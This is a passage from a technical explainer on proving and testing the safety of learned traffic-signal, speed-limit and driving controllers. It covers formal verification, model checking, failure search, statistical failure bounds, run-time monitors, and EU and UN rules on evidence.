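- −0.5h is between −0.25 and 0
- y is between 0 − 0.25 + 0.1 = −0.15 and 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6.

This doesn't settle the question, because y could still be negative or positive. The lower bound of −0.15 combines an h of 0 in the first term with an h of 0.5 in the second, although h can't have both values at once. A person would simplify h − 0.5h to 0.5h, but in a larger network the two terms may pass through different neurons, and simple intervals don't record that both terms depend on the same value.

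Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If q is at most w, then h = 0 and y = 0.1. If q exceeds w, then h = q − w, so the verifier can combine the terms:

y = 0.5(q − w) + 0.1.

This is always more than 0.1 and at most 0.35. The two cases cover every allowed input, so y is at least 0.1 and the claim is proved.

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive may double the number of cases. Marzari and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponentially growing run times in the worst case. Faster tools therefore bound each neuron's output with a straight line above and another below, and track how later terms depend on the same neuron. In the example, the lower line h ≥ 0 gives y ≥ 0.1 without splitting into cases.

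These tools have improved a great deal. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reported that no verifier could handle its driving network, with three layers of 600 neurons, in a reasonable time. A leading tool had been tested only on networks with up to 300 neurons per layer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of test problems.

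Marzari and colleagues compare tools on learned policies for tasks such as cart-pole, landing a spacecraft and avoiding aircraft collisions, but do not test any traffic controllers. Some tools map the whole region of inputs where a policy breaks a rule. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact map took an hour and three quarters, while an approximate method found about 90 per cent of the region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06 per cent. Such a map for the speed limit policy would show whether the policy breaks the rule only when a detector is faulty or also in ordinary traffic.

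### From one decision to behaviour over time

Engineers can use reachability analysis to establish how long a queue can become, which a proof about single decisions doesn't do. The analysis computes all the states that could follow from a starting set, then all the states that could follow from those, and so on.

Suppose a controller gives green to the east whenever at least ten cars are waiting there, and to the north otherwise. In each five-second step, up to two cars join the eastern queue, and a green lets three leave. The queue starts with four to six cars. After one step it has four to eight cars, and after two steps four to ten.

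From then on, some of the possible queues get a green light. A queue of nine or fewer can grow to 11 at most, while one of 10 or 11 shrinks to between 7 and 10. The possible queues now range from 4 to 11 cars, and another step gives the same range. The queue can therefore never exceed 11 cars.

The proof relies on at most two cars arriving per step. If a concert sends up to four cars per step, a queue of ten under the same controller can grow to 11 even during a green, and the queue no longer has an upper limit.

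With a neural network, the computed set is usually somewhat larger than the true one, and the excess carries into the next step. After enough steps, the set may include a jam that could never happen. Another method writes all the steps as one large problem. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that this requires one copy of the network per step. A signal controller that decides every five seconds would need 100 copies to cover a little over eight minutes.

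Researchers state properties over time in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses it to require that, for the next 100 steps, there are always at most 20 cars behind each traffic light in a grid. It estimates from 1,000 simulations how often trained policies meet this requirement, but does not prove that they always will.

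A property may also concern the total reward. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, prove limits on a policy's expected reward when its observations contain random errors. They train a second network, h, and check that every state before the end of a run satisfies

r + E[h(next state)] ≤ h(current state).

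Here r is the reward for the current step and E is the average over the random errors. The reward so far plus h then never rises on average. If h is at least K wherever a run can end, the expected total reward from a starting state s₀ is at most h(s₀) − K. Reversing the inequality similarly gives a lower limit.

At a junction, such a proof could establish an upper limit on the extra waiting caused by noisy detectors. But the method needs an exact rule for how each action changes the state. Zhi and colleagues had such rules for their four standard control tasks, but nobody has one for how drivers behave.

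### Model checking with COOL-MC

Reachability analysis finds what could happen, while probabilistic model checking computes how likely it is. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that applies probabilistic model checking to learned policies. It runs the network on the starting state to get an action, uses a model of the environment to find which states can follow, and repeats this for every new state. The result is a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. The tool needs only the network's action in each state, so the number of states matters much more than the size of the network.

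The probability of eventually failing from state s is

p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) × p(s′),

where the sum covers all possible next states s′. It is 1 for a state that counts as a failure and 0 for one from which failure is impossible. Suppose an action leads to safety with a probability of 0.3 and to a doubtful state with 0.7, and a fifth of the runs that reach the doubtful state fail. The probability of failure is then 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 per cent. The model checker solves such equations for all states together.

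The application closest to traffic is road maintenance. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years under a limited budget. Each year the policy chooses no work, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each bridge. Its neural network has four layers of 512 neurons. The policy can reach 27,856 states, and the tool took 51 seconds to compute a 3.55 per cent probability that a bridge fails. Under the best possible policy, that probability is zero. Gross warns that these figures come from artificial rates of decay, so they don't apply to real bridges.

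COOL-MC also combines verification with explanation. One possible explanation for some of the policy's choices is that it neglects the bridges near the end of the plan, because failures after year 20 carry no penalty. To test this, Gross altered the policy's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four. The probability of failure rose to 7.5 per cent, so the apparent year affects safety. A further query about spending under the false year would show whether the policy does less maintenance or chooses its repairs badly.

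Gross also computed gradient scores and found that the policy was biased towards bridge 1. Even when only bridge 2 was in poor condition, the score for bridge 1's condition was higher (1.43 compared with 1.11). But when Gross reduced bridge 1's ten condition ratings to three levels, the probability of failure hardly changed. So the policy may be sensitive to bridge 1 without needing its exact rating. Hiding each bridge's rating in turn and recomputing the probability would show whether the bias makes failures more likely.

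A second paper by Gross (2026), *COOL-MC*, did something similar for a policy that orders blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The chain had 5,209 states, compared with 1.68 million in the full model. The probability of running out within 100 days was 2.9 per cent, and removing the inputs for the freshest stock increased it most. In about half of the cases where platelets ran out, the stock fell from at least five units to zero in a single step. Engineers could use the same kind of query to compute how often a queue blocks the next junction without first reaching a warning level.

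Traffic is harder because COOL-MC needs a finite list of states, and each added location multiplies their number. Even if traffic at each of the 34 westbound gantries on Interstate 24 were described only as "free" or "jammed", there would be about 17 billion combinations. A policy reaches only some of them, but a useful model would also need speeds, occupancies and drivers' reactions. A proof about one junction or a short stretch of road is more realistic.

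### Steering between clear weather and fog

*Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, September 2026) reports proofs for four networks, with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, that steer a simulated car from camera images. The networks learned by imitating an expert controller, not by reinforcement learning, but the proof method depends only on the finished network.

For each of many places along a road, the researchers rendered one clear image and one with fog, night or low sun. They then considered every blend of the two:

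x(s) = x_clear + s(x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The single number s is the strength of the disturbance. The verifier divides the range of s into 16 pieces and bounds the steering on each. With only four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the allowed limit, because wider pieces give looser bounds, as in the hand calculation.

The limit comes from a simple model of how a car turns. A constant steering error Δδ moves a car sideways by

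v²T²Δδ / (2L)

in T seconds, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the axles. The car had 0.668 metres of room on each side of its lane. At 20 mph and with T at 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up all of it. The property is that the change in steering relative to the clear image, averaged over the whole route, stays within this limit. It must do so even if the strength changes from place to place.

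For one of the two roads, an urban arterial, the proof covers 133 places. Trying ten strengths at each place would require 10¹³³ combinations, but the proof's calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. Ghalan and colleagues compared the results with simulated drives. All six results agreed with the drives on the highway, and four of six agreed on the arterial. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed, because some patterns of varying strength along the road would have pushed the average past the limit. No single simulated drive could produce such a pattern.

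For a network trained only in clear weather, the average steering change on the arterial road was 0.69 times the limit in full fog but 1.01 times the limit at a fog strength of 0.41. For low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at a strength of 0.60. Both cases would have passed a check at full strength, although the car left its lane in both. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the tested conditions.

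This conclusion has a problem. The cars were driven at full strength, where the calculated change was within the limit, and a failure at a strength of 0.41 can't explain why a car left its lane at a strength of 1. The cause may instead be that once a car drifts, its camera records images that the proof didn't cover. The researchers plan drives at intermediate strengths, which would help identify the cause and show how well a blend of two images represents real half-strength fog.

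The averaging can also hide a local failure. If the steering change were three times the limit at three neighbouring places on the arterial road, which cover about five seconds of driving, the average would rise by only 3 × 3/133, or about 0.07 of the limit, yet the car could leave its lane. The researchers chose T to fit the highway drives, so the agreement on the highway is less independent than it appears. Because the property concerns only the change from clear weather, it doesn't cover errors that the network also makes in clear weather. One approved network used all the room in its lane, to the nearest hundredth of a foot, when it drove in low sun.

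### Rules for a policy seen only from outside

A regulator may have no access to the network. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) check policies without such access by recording what the policies do and comparing the recordings with rules in temporal logic. They wrote three rules for a policy that plays the racing game Mario Kart and three for a small wheeled robot. One racing rule requires a car that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps.

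Each recorded run gets a score for how well it satisfies a rule. If the rule is that speed must stay below 90 km/h, a run with a top speed of 102 km/h scores −12. The researchers recorded 100 runs, changed the rewards to discourage the violations they found, retrained the policy and recorded 100 more. The share of runs that obeyed the track rule rose from 8 to 99 per cent. Across the six rules, the average gain was 39.5 percentage points. The paper's summary gives 43.8, apparently because it counts a gain of 27 points as 53.

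ROVER proves nothing about unrecorded runs, although its full title includes the word "verification". Even 100 good runs don't prove that a policy always obeys a rule, because a single bad run would refute the claim. Sakano and colleagues say they do not address whether the recordings cover enough situations. After retraining, only one run broke the track rule, but it did so as badly as the worst run before retraining.

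| Study | Network | Property | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, bridges | Four layers of 512 neurons | Probability that a bridge fails within 20 years | All 27,856 states the policy reaches in the model | 51 seconds |
| Ghalan and colleagues | 5,152 to 101,888 neurons | Average steering change stays within a limit | Every blend of two images at each place, with 133 places on the arterial road | A few minutes per case |
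| Sakano and colleagues | Treated as unknown | Six rules about behaviour over time | 100 recorded runs per model | Not stated |

Applied to traffic signals, ROVER's method would need only a log of phases and waiting times. A city could require that any driver who has waited two minutes gets a green within the next ten seconds, and check the log for violations without seeing the vendor's software.

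### Five inputs or thousands of pixels

The Interstate 24 network is much easier to prove things about than a camera-based driver. Its five inputs have physical meanings, so engineers can write a condition such as "speed under 30 mph" directly as a range, and they can cover every reading the network could receive. Because the gantries share one network, a single proof about its decisions applies to all of them. Whether such proofs guarantee good behaviour by the whole chain of gantries is a separate question, and Marzari and colleagues list its general form as unsolved.

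Even the smallest network in the steering study receives 84 × 28 pixels in three colours, or 7,056 numbers. No simple range of pixel values corresponds to "the car ahead is slow". If engineers allowed every pixel to vary enough to include night scenes, most of the allowed images would be ones that no camera could take, and a network might fail on those and still drive well.

The blends avoid this by reducing each place to one number. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) instead connects the controller to a second network that generates images from a few numbers, so the combined network has few enough inputs for existing tools to handle. In both cases, the proof covers only images that the method can produce, which may not include a cyclist or a dirty lens. Driving models that also produce text are even harder to verify, because many use attention,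 which the usual bounding methods handle poorly.

### Masks and guards in the proof

Verifying the network alone can give the wrong result for the speed limits drivers see. Suppose a verifier finds that the Interstate 24 network outputs 70 mph when traffic is moving at 25 mph and occupancy is high, which breaks the rule that the output is at most 40 in slow traffic. The speed-matching guard would replace the 70 with 30, so drivers would never see the mistake. If the downstream limit is 30, the mask allows only 30 or 40, so the posted limit satisfies the rule whatever the network outputs.

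A property proved for one component can also fail to hold for the sign. Engineers could prove in one line that the mask enforces the step-down rule, but an operator's cap applied afterwards can still break it. To prove a property of the sign, they have to include the mask, the guards and the operator's settings in the model, which adds little to the calculation.

### What the controller does and why

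Gross writes that verification "alone establishes what the policy does but not why". For example, engineers could prove that, once the minimum green has passed, the signal network that ignores queues gives green to east–west traffic whenever the eastern queue has ten or more cars. But the long queue is not why it gives green, since the network uses only the minimum green to decide.

Testing a second claim would expose the mistake. If the queue is the reason, the network should not make the same choice when the eastern approach is empty and many cars are waiting in the north. The verifier would find a counterexample at once.

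Engineers can also test whether an input matters. They give the verifier two copies of the network whose inputs are the same except for the eastern queue, and it searches for a case in which the copies choose different phases. If it proves that no such case exists, the eastern queue has no effect on the choice anywhere in the stated range, and any explanation that says it does is wrong. The experiments with altered traffic could test this only at the moments the engineers had saved. If the verifier finds a case, the queue matters in at least one state, but it may not have affected the green light that someone wants explained.

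## Testing in simulation and traffic, and checks while the system runs

A proof usually covers only the network, or the network and a simplified model of its surroundings. In a test, engineers run the whole controller in a simulator or on a real road and record what happens. A test can include detectors, guards and drivers' reactions, but its results apply directly only to the traffic they tested.

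### Fixed scenarios

The simplest method is to choose a list of scenarios in advance and run the controller on each. In March 2026, *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* used this method to test what happens when demand differs from that in training. The researchers simulated an imaginary junction between a main street and a smaller cross street. They described demand with origin–destination patterns, which list how many vehicles an hour travel from each approach to each exit. They measured the difference between two patterns on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

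Researchers trained one controller on a single traffic pattern, A, and another on A, B and C. They then tested both on three new patterns, D, E and F, and compared them with actuated signals whose timings were optimised for each test pattern. The comparison was demanding because the learned controllers were not adjusted for the new patterns.

| Test pattern | Difference from A | Difference from the closest of A, B and C | Controller trained on A | Controller trained on A, B and C |
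|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Less delay than actuated signals on all eight movements | The same |
| E | 0.216 | 0.205 | Less delay on most movements, but not for westbound through traffic | Much the same |
| F | 0.455 | 0.347 | Clearly worse than the other controller on several busy movements | Slightly worse than the other controller on left turns from the cross street |
| D | 0.603 | 0.349 | More delay than actuated signals for eastbound through traffic and left turns | Less delay on most movements, slightly more for left turns from the cross street |

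Over ten two-hour runs per controller on pattern A, delay was 11 to 32 per cent lower, depending on the movement. The paper slightly overstates its results when it concludes that the controller trained on three patterns consistently beat actuated signals, even under highly dissimilar demand. Pattern D is far from A but much closer to B, which this controller was trained on. The controller also did slightly worse than actuated signals on the left turns from the cross street, which only 60 vehicles an hour made in each direction. The reward adds up the delay of all vehicles, so a movement with few vehicles has little effect on it.

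The researchers kept demand between 50 and 105 per cent of the junction's capacity because the methods behave similarly outside that range. The results therefore don't cover larger surges in traffic, such as those on the evening of a big concert.

### Searching for failures

A fixed list contains only the problems that its writers thought of. A failure search, which researchers call falsification, uses a program to look for scenarios in which the controller breaks a stated rule. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) guide the search with a policy graph, the kind of surrogate that Climent and colleagues tested on cart-pole. They tried this method on two navigation tasks and on simulated insulin dosing.

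The program groups recorded states into nodes and gives each node a learned estimate of its risk, which is the expected total of future safety costs. A model checker uses the graph to compute how likely the policy is to reach its goal without entering an unsafe node. If the probability is too low, the checker returns a path that leads into danger. One such path, from a navigation task, runs through three nodes with estimated risks of −0.5, 0.99 and 1.0. The nodes are labelled with phrases such as "near the start".

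If the model checker finds nothing, Le and colleagues run the policy again from the riskiest recorded states, because the recordings may lack the events that lead to a failure. They estimate how familiar each new state is by comparing the outputs of five separately trained networks, which tend to differ on states unlike any in the recordings. When a state is familiar, the program shifts it towards states where the policy's own forecasts are poor. It reports a violation when the estimated risk passes a threshold.

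This search found significantly more violations than searches that relied on uncertainty alone or on random changes, and the violations were more varied. But each violation is a prediction by the risk estimate, which can be wrong. For example, the estimate of −0.5 for one node must be too low, because safety costs in this method are never negative. A shifted state may also be impossible, and a graph that merges states may contain a path that no real run follows. Engineers should therefore replay each violation in the simulator, from a state that traffic can produce, before they count it.

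A single confirmed failure can refute an explanation. For example, if an explanation implies that the controller never keeps a side street waiting while the main road is empty, one case of this happening proves it wrong. The number of failures found doesn't measure how often the controller fails, though, because the program picks scenarios for being dangerous, not in proportion to how often they occur.

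People also have to make sense of the failures. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior*, Gros, Groß and colleagues built a display for a learned policy that drives on a simple grid of squares. It marks on a map where the policy crashed or came within three time steps of a crash. Half of 68 students used the display, and the other half saw only a plain record of the drives. When the students had to find seven types of situation themselves, those with the display gave about 15 per cent more correct answers and explained 90 per cent of these correctly. When they had to classify situations that the researchers had picked, the difference was not statistically significant. The display helps people see when a crash became unavoidable, but not why the policy drove into that position.

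### Repeated sampling and rare failures

To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to draw scenarios at random from a stated distribution. If the controller fails in a share p of them, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials. Three million two-hour runs like those at the simulated junction would amount to about 685 years of traffic. Ten runs can show a difference in average delay, but even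 if none fails, the bound is 26 per cent, which can't rule out gridlock in one run out of fifty.

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds such sampling into training. A scenario here is a starting state plus a sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise or an outside force. The program trains a network on a set of scenarios and then draws new ones. If the network fails on one, the program adds it to the training set and starts again. If the network passes, the program widens the range of starting states and repeats the process. At the end, the engineers have a controller, a region of starting states and a guarantee that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability that a random scenario breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward is at most ε.

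Curcio and colleagues used cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor drone, where their verified regions were 6.14 and 224 times as large as those certified by a standard mathematical method. But the mathematical certificate covers every state in the smaller region, provided that its model of the physics holds, while the sampled guarantee allows a share ε of failures in the larger region, and these could all lie in one corner. The researchers also ran their controllers on real hardware, with and without strong disturbances, and found that a larger verified region was essential for success there.

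The confidence describes the test rather than the controller, because a controller whose true failure rate was above ε would still pass with a probability of up to δ. Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad controller will pass at least once. Suppose that 16 releases of a controller, the number on Interstate 24 by the end of 2024, all had failure rates just above the bound. If each were given a fresh test at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one would pass would be up to 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent.

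The formula also assumes independent trials, but decisions made seconds apart on one road are not independent. A single jam can affect many gantries for an hour, and a software fault could affect all of them every 30 seconds. Suppose none of the 34 million decisions on Interstate 24 between March and September 2024 had broken a given rule. The upper bound on the failure rate would be about one in 11 million decisions if each decision counts as a trial, but about one day in 60 if each of the 185 days counts as one.

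A common correction gives results between these two extremes. If the m decisions made on the same day have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 193,000 decisions a day and a correlation of only 0.01, the 34 million decisions are worth about 17,600. Nobody can measure the correlation between failures that haven't happened yet, so it is safer to count days.

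### What a simulator leaves out

Running more simulated trials doesn't correct a mistake in the simulator, because every trial repeats it. The junction in the March 2026 study has no right turns, and the simulated drivers follow SUMO's default settings, which nobody adjusted to match a real street. The controller receives the exact number of vehicles in each lane, and the researchers list imperfect data and sensor failures as future work.

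A sensor fault can make an explanation wrong even if the network works exactly as it did in simulation. Suppose engineers have confirmed, by removing simulated cars, that a controller gives green to the approach with the longest queue. Low sun then blinds the camera that counts cars on the eastern approach, and its reading drops to zero. The network responds to the readings as it did before, so the light stays green for three cars on the northern approach while twelve wait on the eastern one. The explanation the engineers confirmed holds only while the readings match the actual queues.

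An explanation of the controller's decision, such as "The limit dropped to 50 because traffic had slowed", can be true even if every driver ignores the sign. But if the explanation claims an effect on traffic, as in "The limit dropped to 50, and this kept the jam from growing", its truth depends on how many drivers slow down. Engineers can test that effect by running the simulator with and without the lower limit, but the result holds only for the driver behaviour they assumed. In the simulator where the Interstate 24 policy learned, 5 per cent of drivers obeyed the signs.

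Unusual demand puts the controller in states where nobody has checked the explanation. For example, a surrogate fitted under pattern A could fail under pattern D, where the controller also performs worse than actuated signals on some movements. Engineers should therefore record the range of traffic over which they tested an explanation, so that operators know when traffic is outside it.

### What recorded traffic can and cannot add

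Recordings from the road include real detector faults, weather and the actual mix of traffic demand. Engineers can use them to repeat their checks of an explanation in open loop and to count how often real readings fall outside the range covered in simulation.

A recording can't show what traffic would have done after a different choice. If the signals gave green to the north at 8:00 and the new controller would have chosen the east, the next readings it receives come from traffic it would not have produced. Disagreements soon appear even if the controller agrees with 90 per cent of the recorded decisions. At twelve decisions a minute, only 28 per cent of one-minute stretches contain no disagreements, assuming the disagreements are independent.

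The same problem affects tests of end-to-end driving systems, in which the whole process from sensor data to planned movement is trained for the final driving task. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of the field, explains that replaying recorded drives measures how closely a model imitates the original driver, but can't show whether the model would recover from its own small errors, how other drivers would react to it, or whether a different path would have been better.

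Guan and colleagues also cite evidence that models can do well on such tests by relying on the car's own motion instead of its cameras. A model that predicts braking because the car is already slowing down can get the same score as one that has detected a pedestrian. Newer tests score a planned path for safety and progress but keep the other vehicles on their recorded tracks. These scores agree with closed-loop results better than distance from the recorded path does, but closed-loop testing still sometimes reverses the ranking of two models.

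Trials on the street can supply some of the information that recordings lack. A city could randomly assign days to the learned controller or the old timings. Over enough days, the difference in average delay would show the controller's effect, but not what would have happened at 8:00 on a particular Tuesday if the light had been green for the east approach.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

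Because no test covers everything, engineers also check the system while it runs. A monitor tracks its inputs and outputs, and a fallback controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. At a junction, the fallback might be a fixed timetable. For cars, Guan and colleagues mention cautious braking and rule-based lane keeping.

Some monitors check for broken rules. In a car, they can reject a planned path that leaves the drivable area, exceeds the speed limit or comes too close in time to a collision. Other monitors look for unfamiliar inputs. These need to check readings in combination, because an empty queue and a packed lane are each normal but don't occur together. Le and colleagues' search uses five networks to measure how familiar a whole state is, based on the largest disagreement between any two of them. At run time, their system also switches to a fallback policy when the risk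 passes a threshold.

Guan and colleagues warn that uncertainty estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions change, which is when monitoring depends on them most. False alarms are also a problem. A controller that decides every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand would cause about 17 needless handovers a day.

The best run-time checks provide guarantees. Suppose every approach has the guard suggested earlier for side streets, which forces a green after 120 seconds of red. If another phase has just started, the guard has to wait for that phase's minimum green, say ten seconds, and then for five seconds of yellow and all-red. As long as each forced green ends after its minimum when another approach is due for one, no approach stays red for more than 135 seconds.

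This guard needs only a clock, so it works even if a detector is broken. A guard that acts when a queue reaches twenty cars gives a weaker guarantee, because it depends on the queue reading. Similarly, if a failed detector caused the alarm, a fallback that uses the same detector will make the same mistake.

The 135-second limit would hold even if a random number generator chose the phases, so engineers can rely on it without understanding the network. But it can't help them explain the network, because an explanation has to distinguish this network from any other running under the same guard. When the guard forces a green, though, "this approach had been red for 120 seconds" is the actual reason.

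Run-time checks can also cause problems. Guan and colleagues point out that too-frequent emergency braking may lead to rear-end collisions, and that an overcautious monitor can leave a car unable to move. A filter may also hide weaknesses in the planner it checks. Guan and colleagues ask researchers to report what triggers a filter, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress and comfort. The published guard counts from Interstate 24 provide some of this information for speed limits.

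Guan and colleagues' survey of end-to-end driving finds that most public papers offer better test scores or added safety filters instead of proofs of safety. The survey leaves out company systems that disclose too little to compare, so robotaxi operators may have evidence that it doesn't cover. Most of the systems it includes learned mainly by imitation, with reinforcement learning in a smaller role.

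### What official rules accept as evidence

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the management of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) gives the example of a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. A program that only analyses traffic flow would not qualify. A signal controller counts only if its operator is a road authority or similar body that a member state has identified as critical.

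Since that draft, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes systems that serve solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for this group of high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

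A vendor could now describe a learned signal controller as a tool for reducing delay, and its classification would then depend on the harm its failure could cause. For a similar system, the Commission's draft lists blocked ambulances and crashes at busy junctions as possible harms. But under the draft, assessors should also consider any backup system that could prevent the harm. A fixed guard against conflicting greens might therefore help keep the controller out of the high-risk class, even though it doesn't help anyone understand the controller.

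For systems in that class, the Act's requirements concern tested behaviour more than explanations. Providers must test their systems, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and give authorities the documentation they need to assess compliance. Article 13 also requires enough transparency for the operator to interpret the system's output, but it doesn't set a test of whether an explanation is faithful. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but it exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic.

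Cars come under separate law on vehicle approval, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted common rules for fully automated driving, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules consist of a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Neither applies to traffic signals or speed limit signs.

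GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises what the technical regulation requires of manufacturers:

- a safety management system
- tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads
- a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system can handle the whole driving task safely
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that vehicles must store driving data and that the evidence must show "no unreasonable risk". According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said in March that both regulations rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A June proposal would also require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool.

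Regulation No. 185 will start to apply in January 2027, according to The Straits Times. A United Nations (2026) notice from 30 July states that it will apply in every country party to the underlying agreement, except those that object or opt out. Guidance on what evidence authorities should accept was still a draft in the spring, and a revised version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

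None of the published summaries lists explanations of individual driving decisions among the requirements. A manufacturer could still include one in its safety case, for instance to argue that a car brakes because it detects pedestrians. An assessor could then ask for an experiment that removes the pedestrian and keeps everything else the same.
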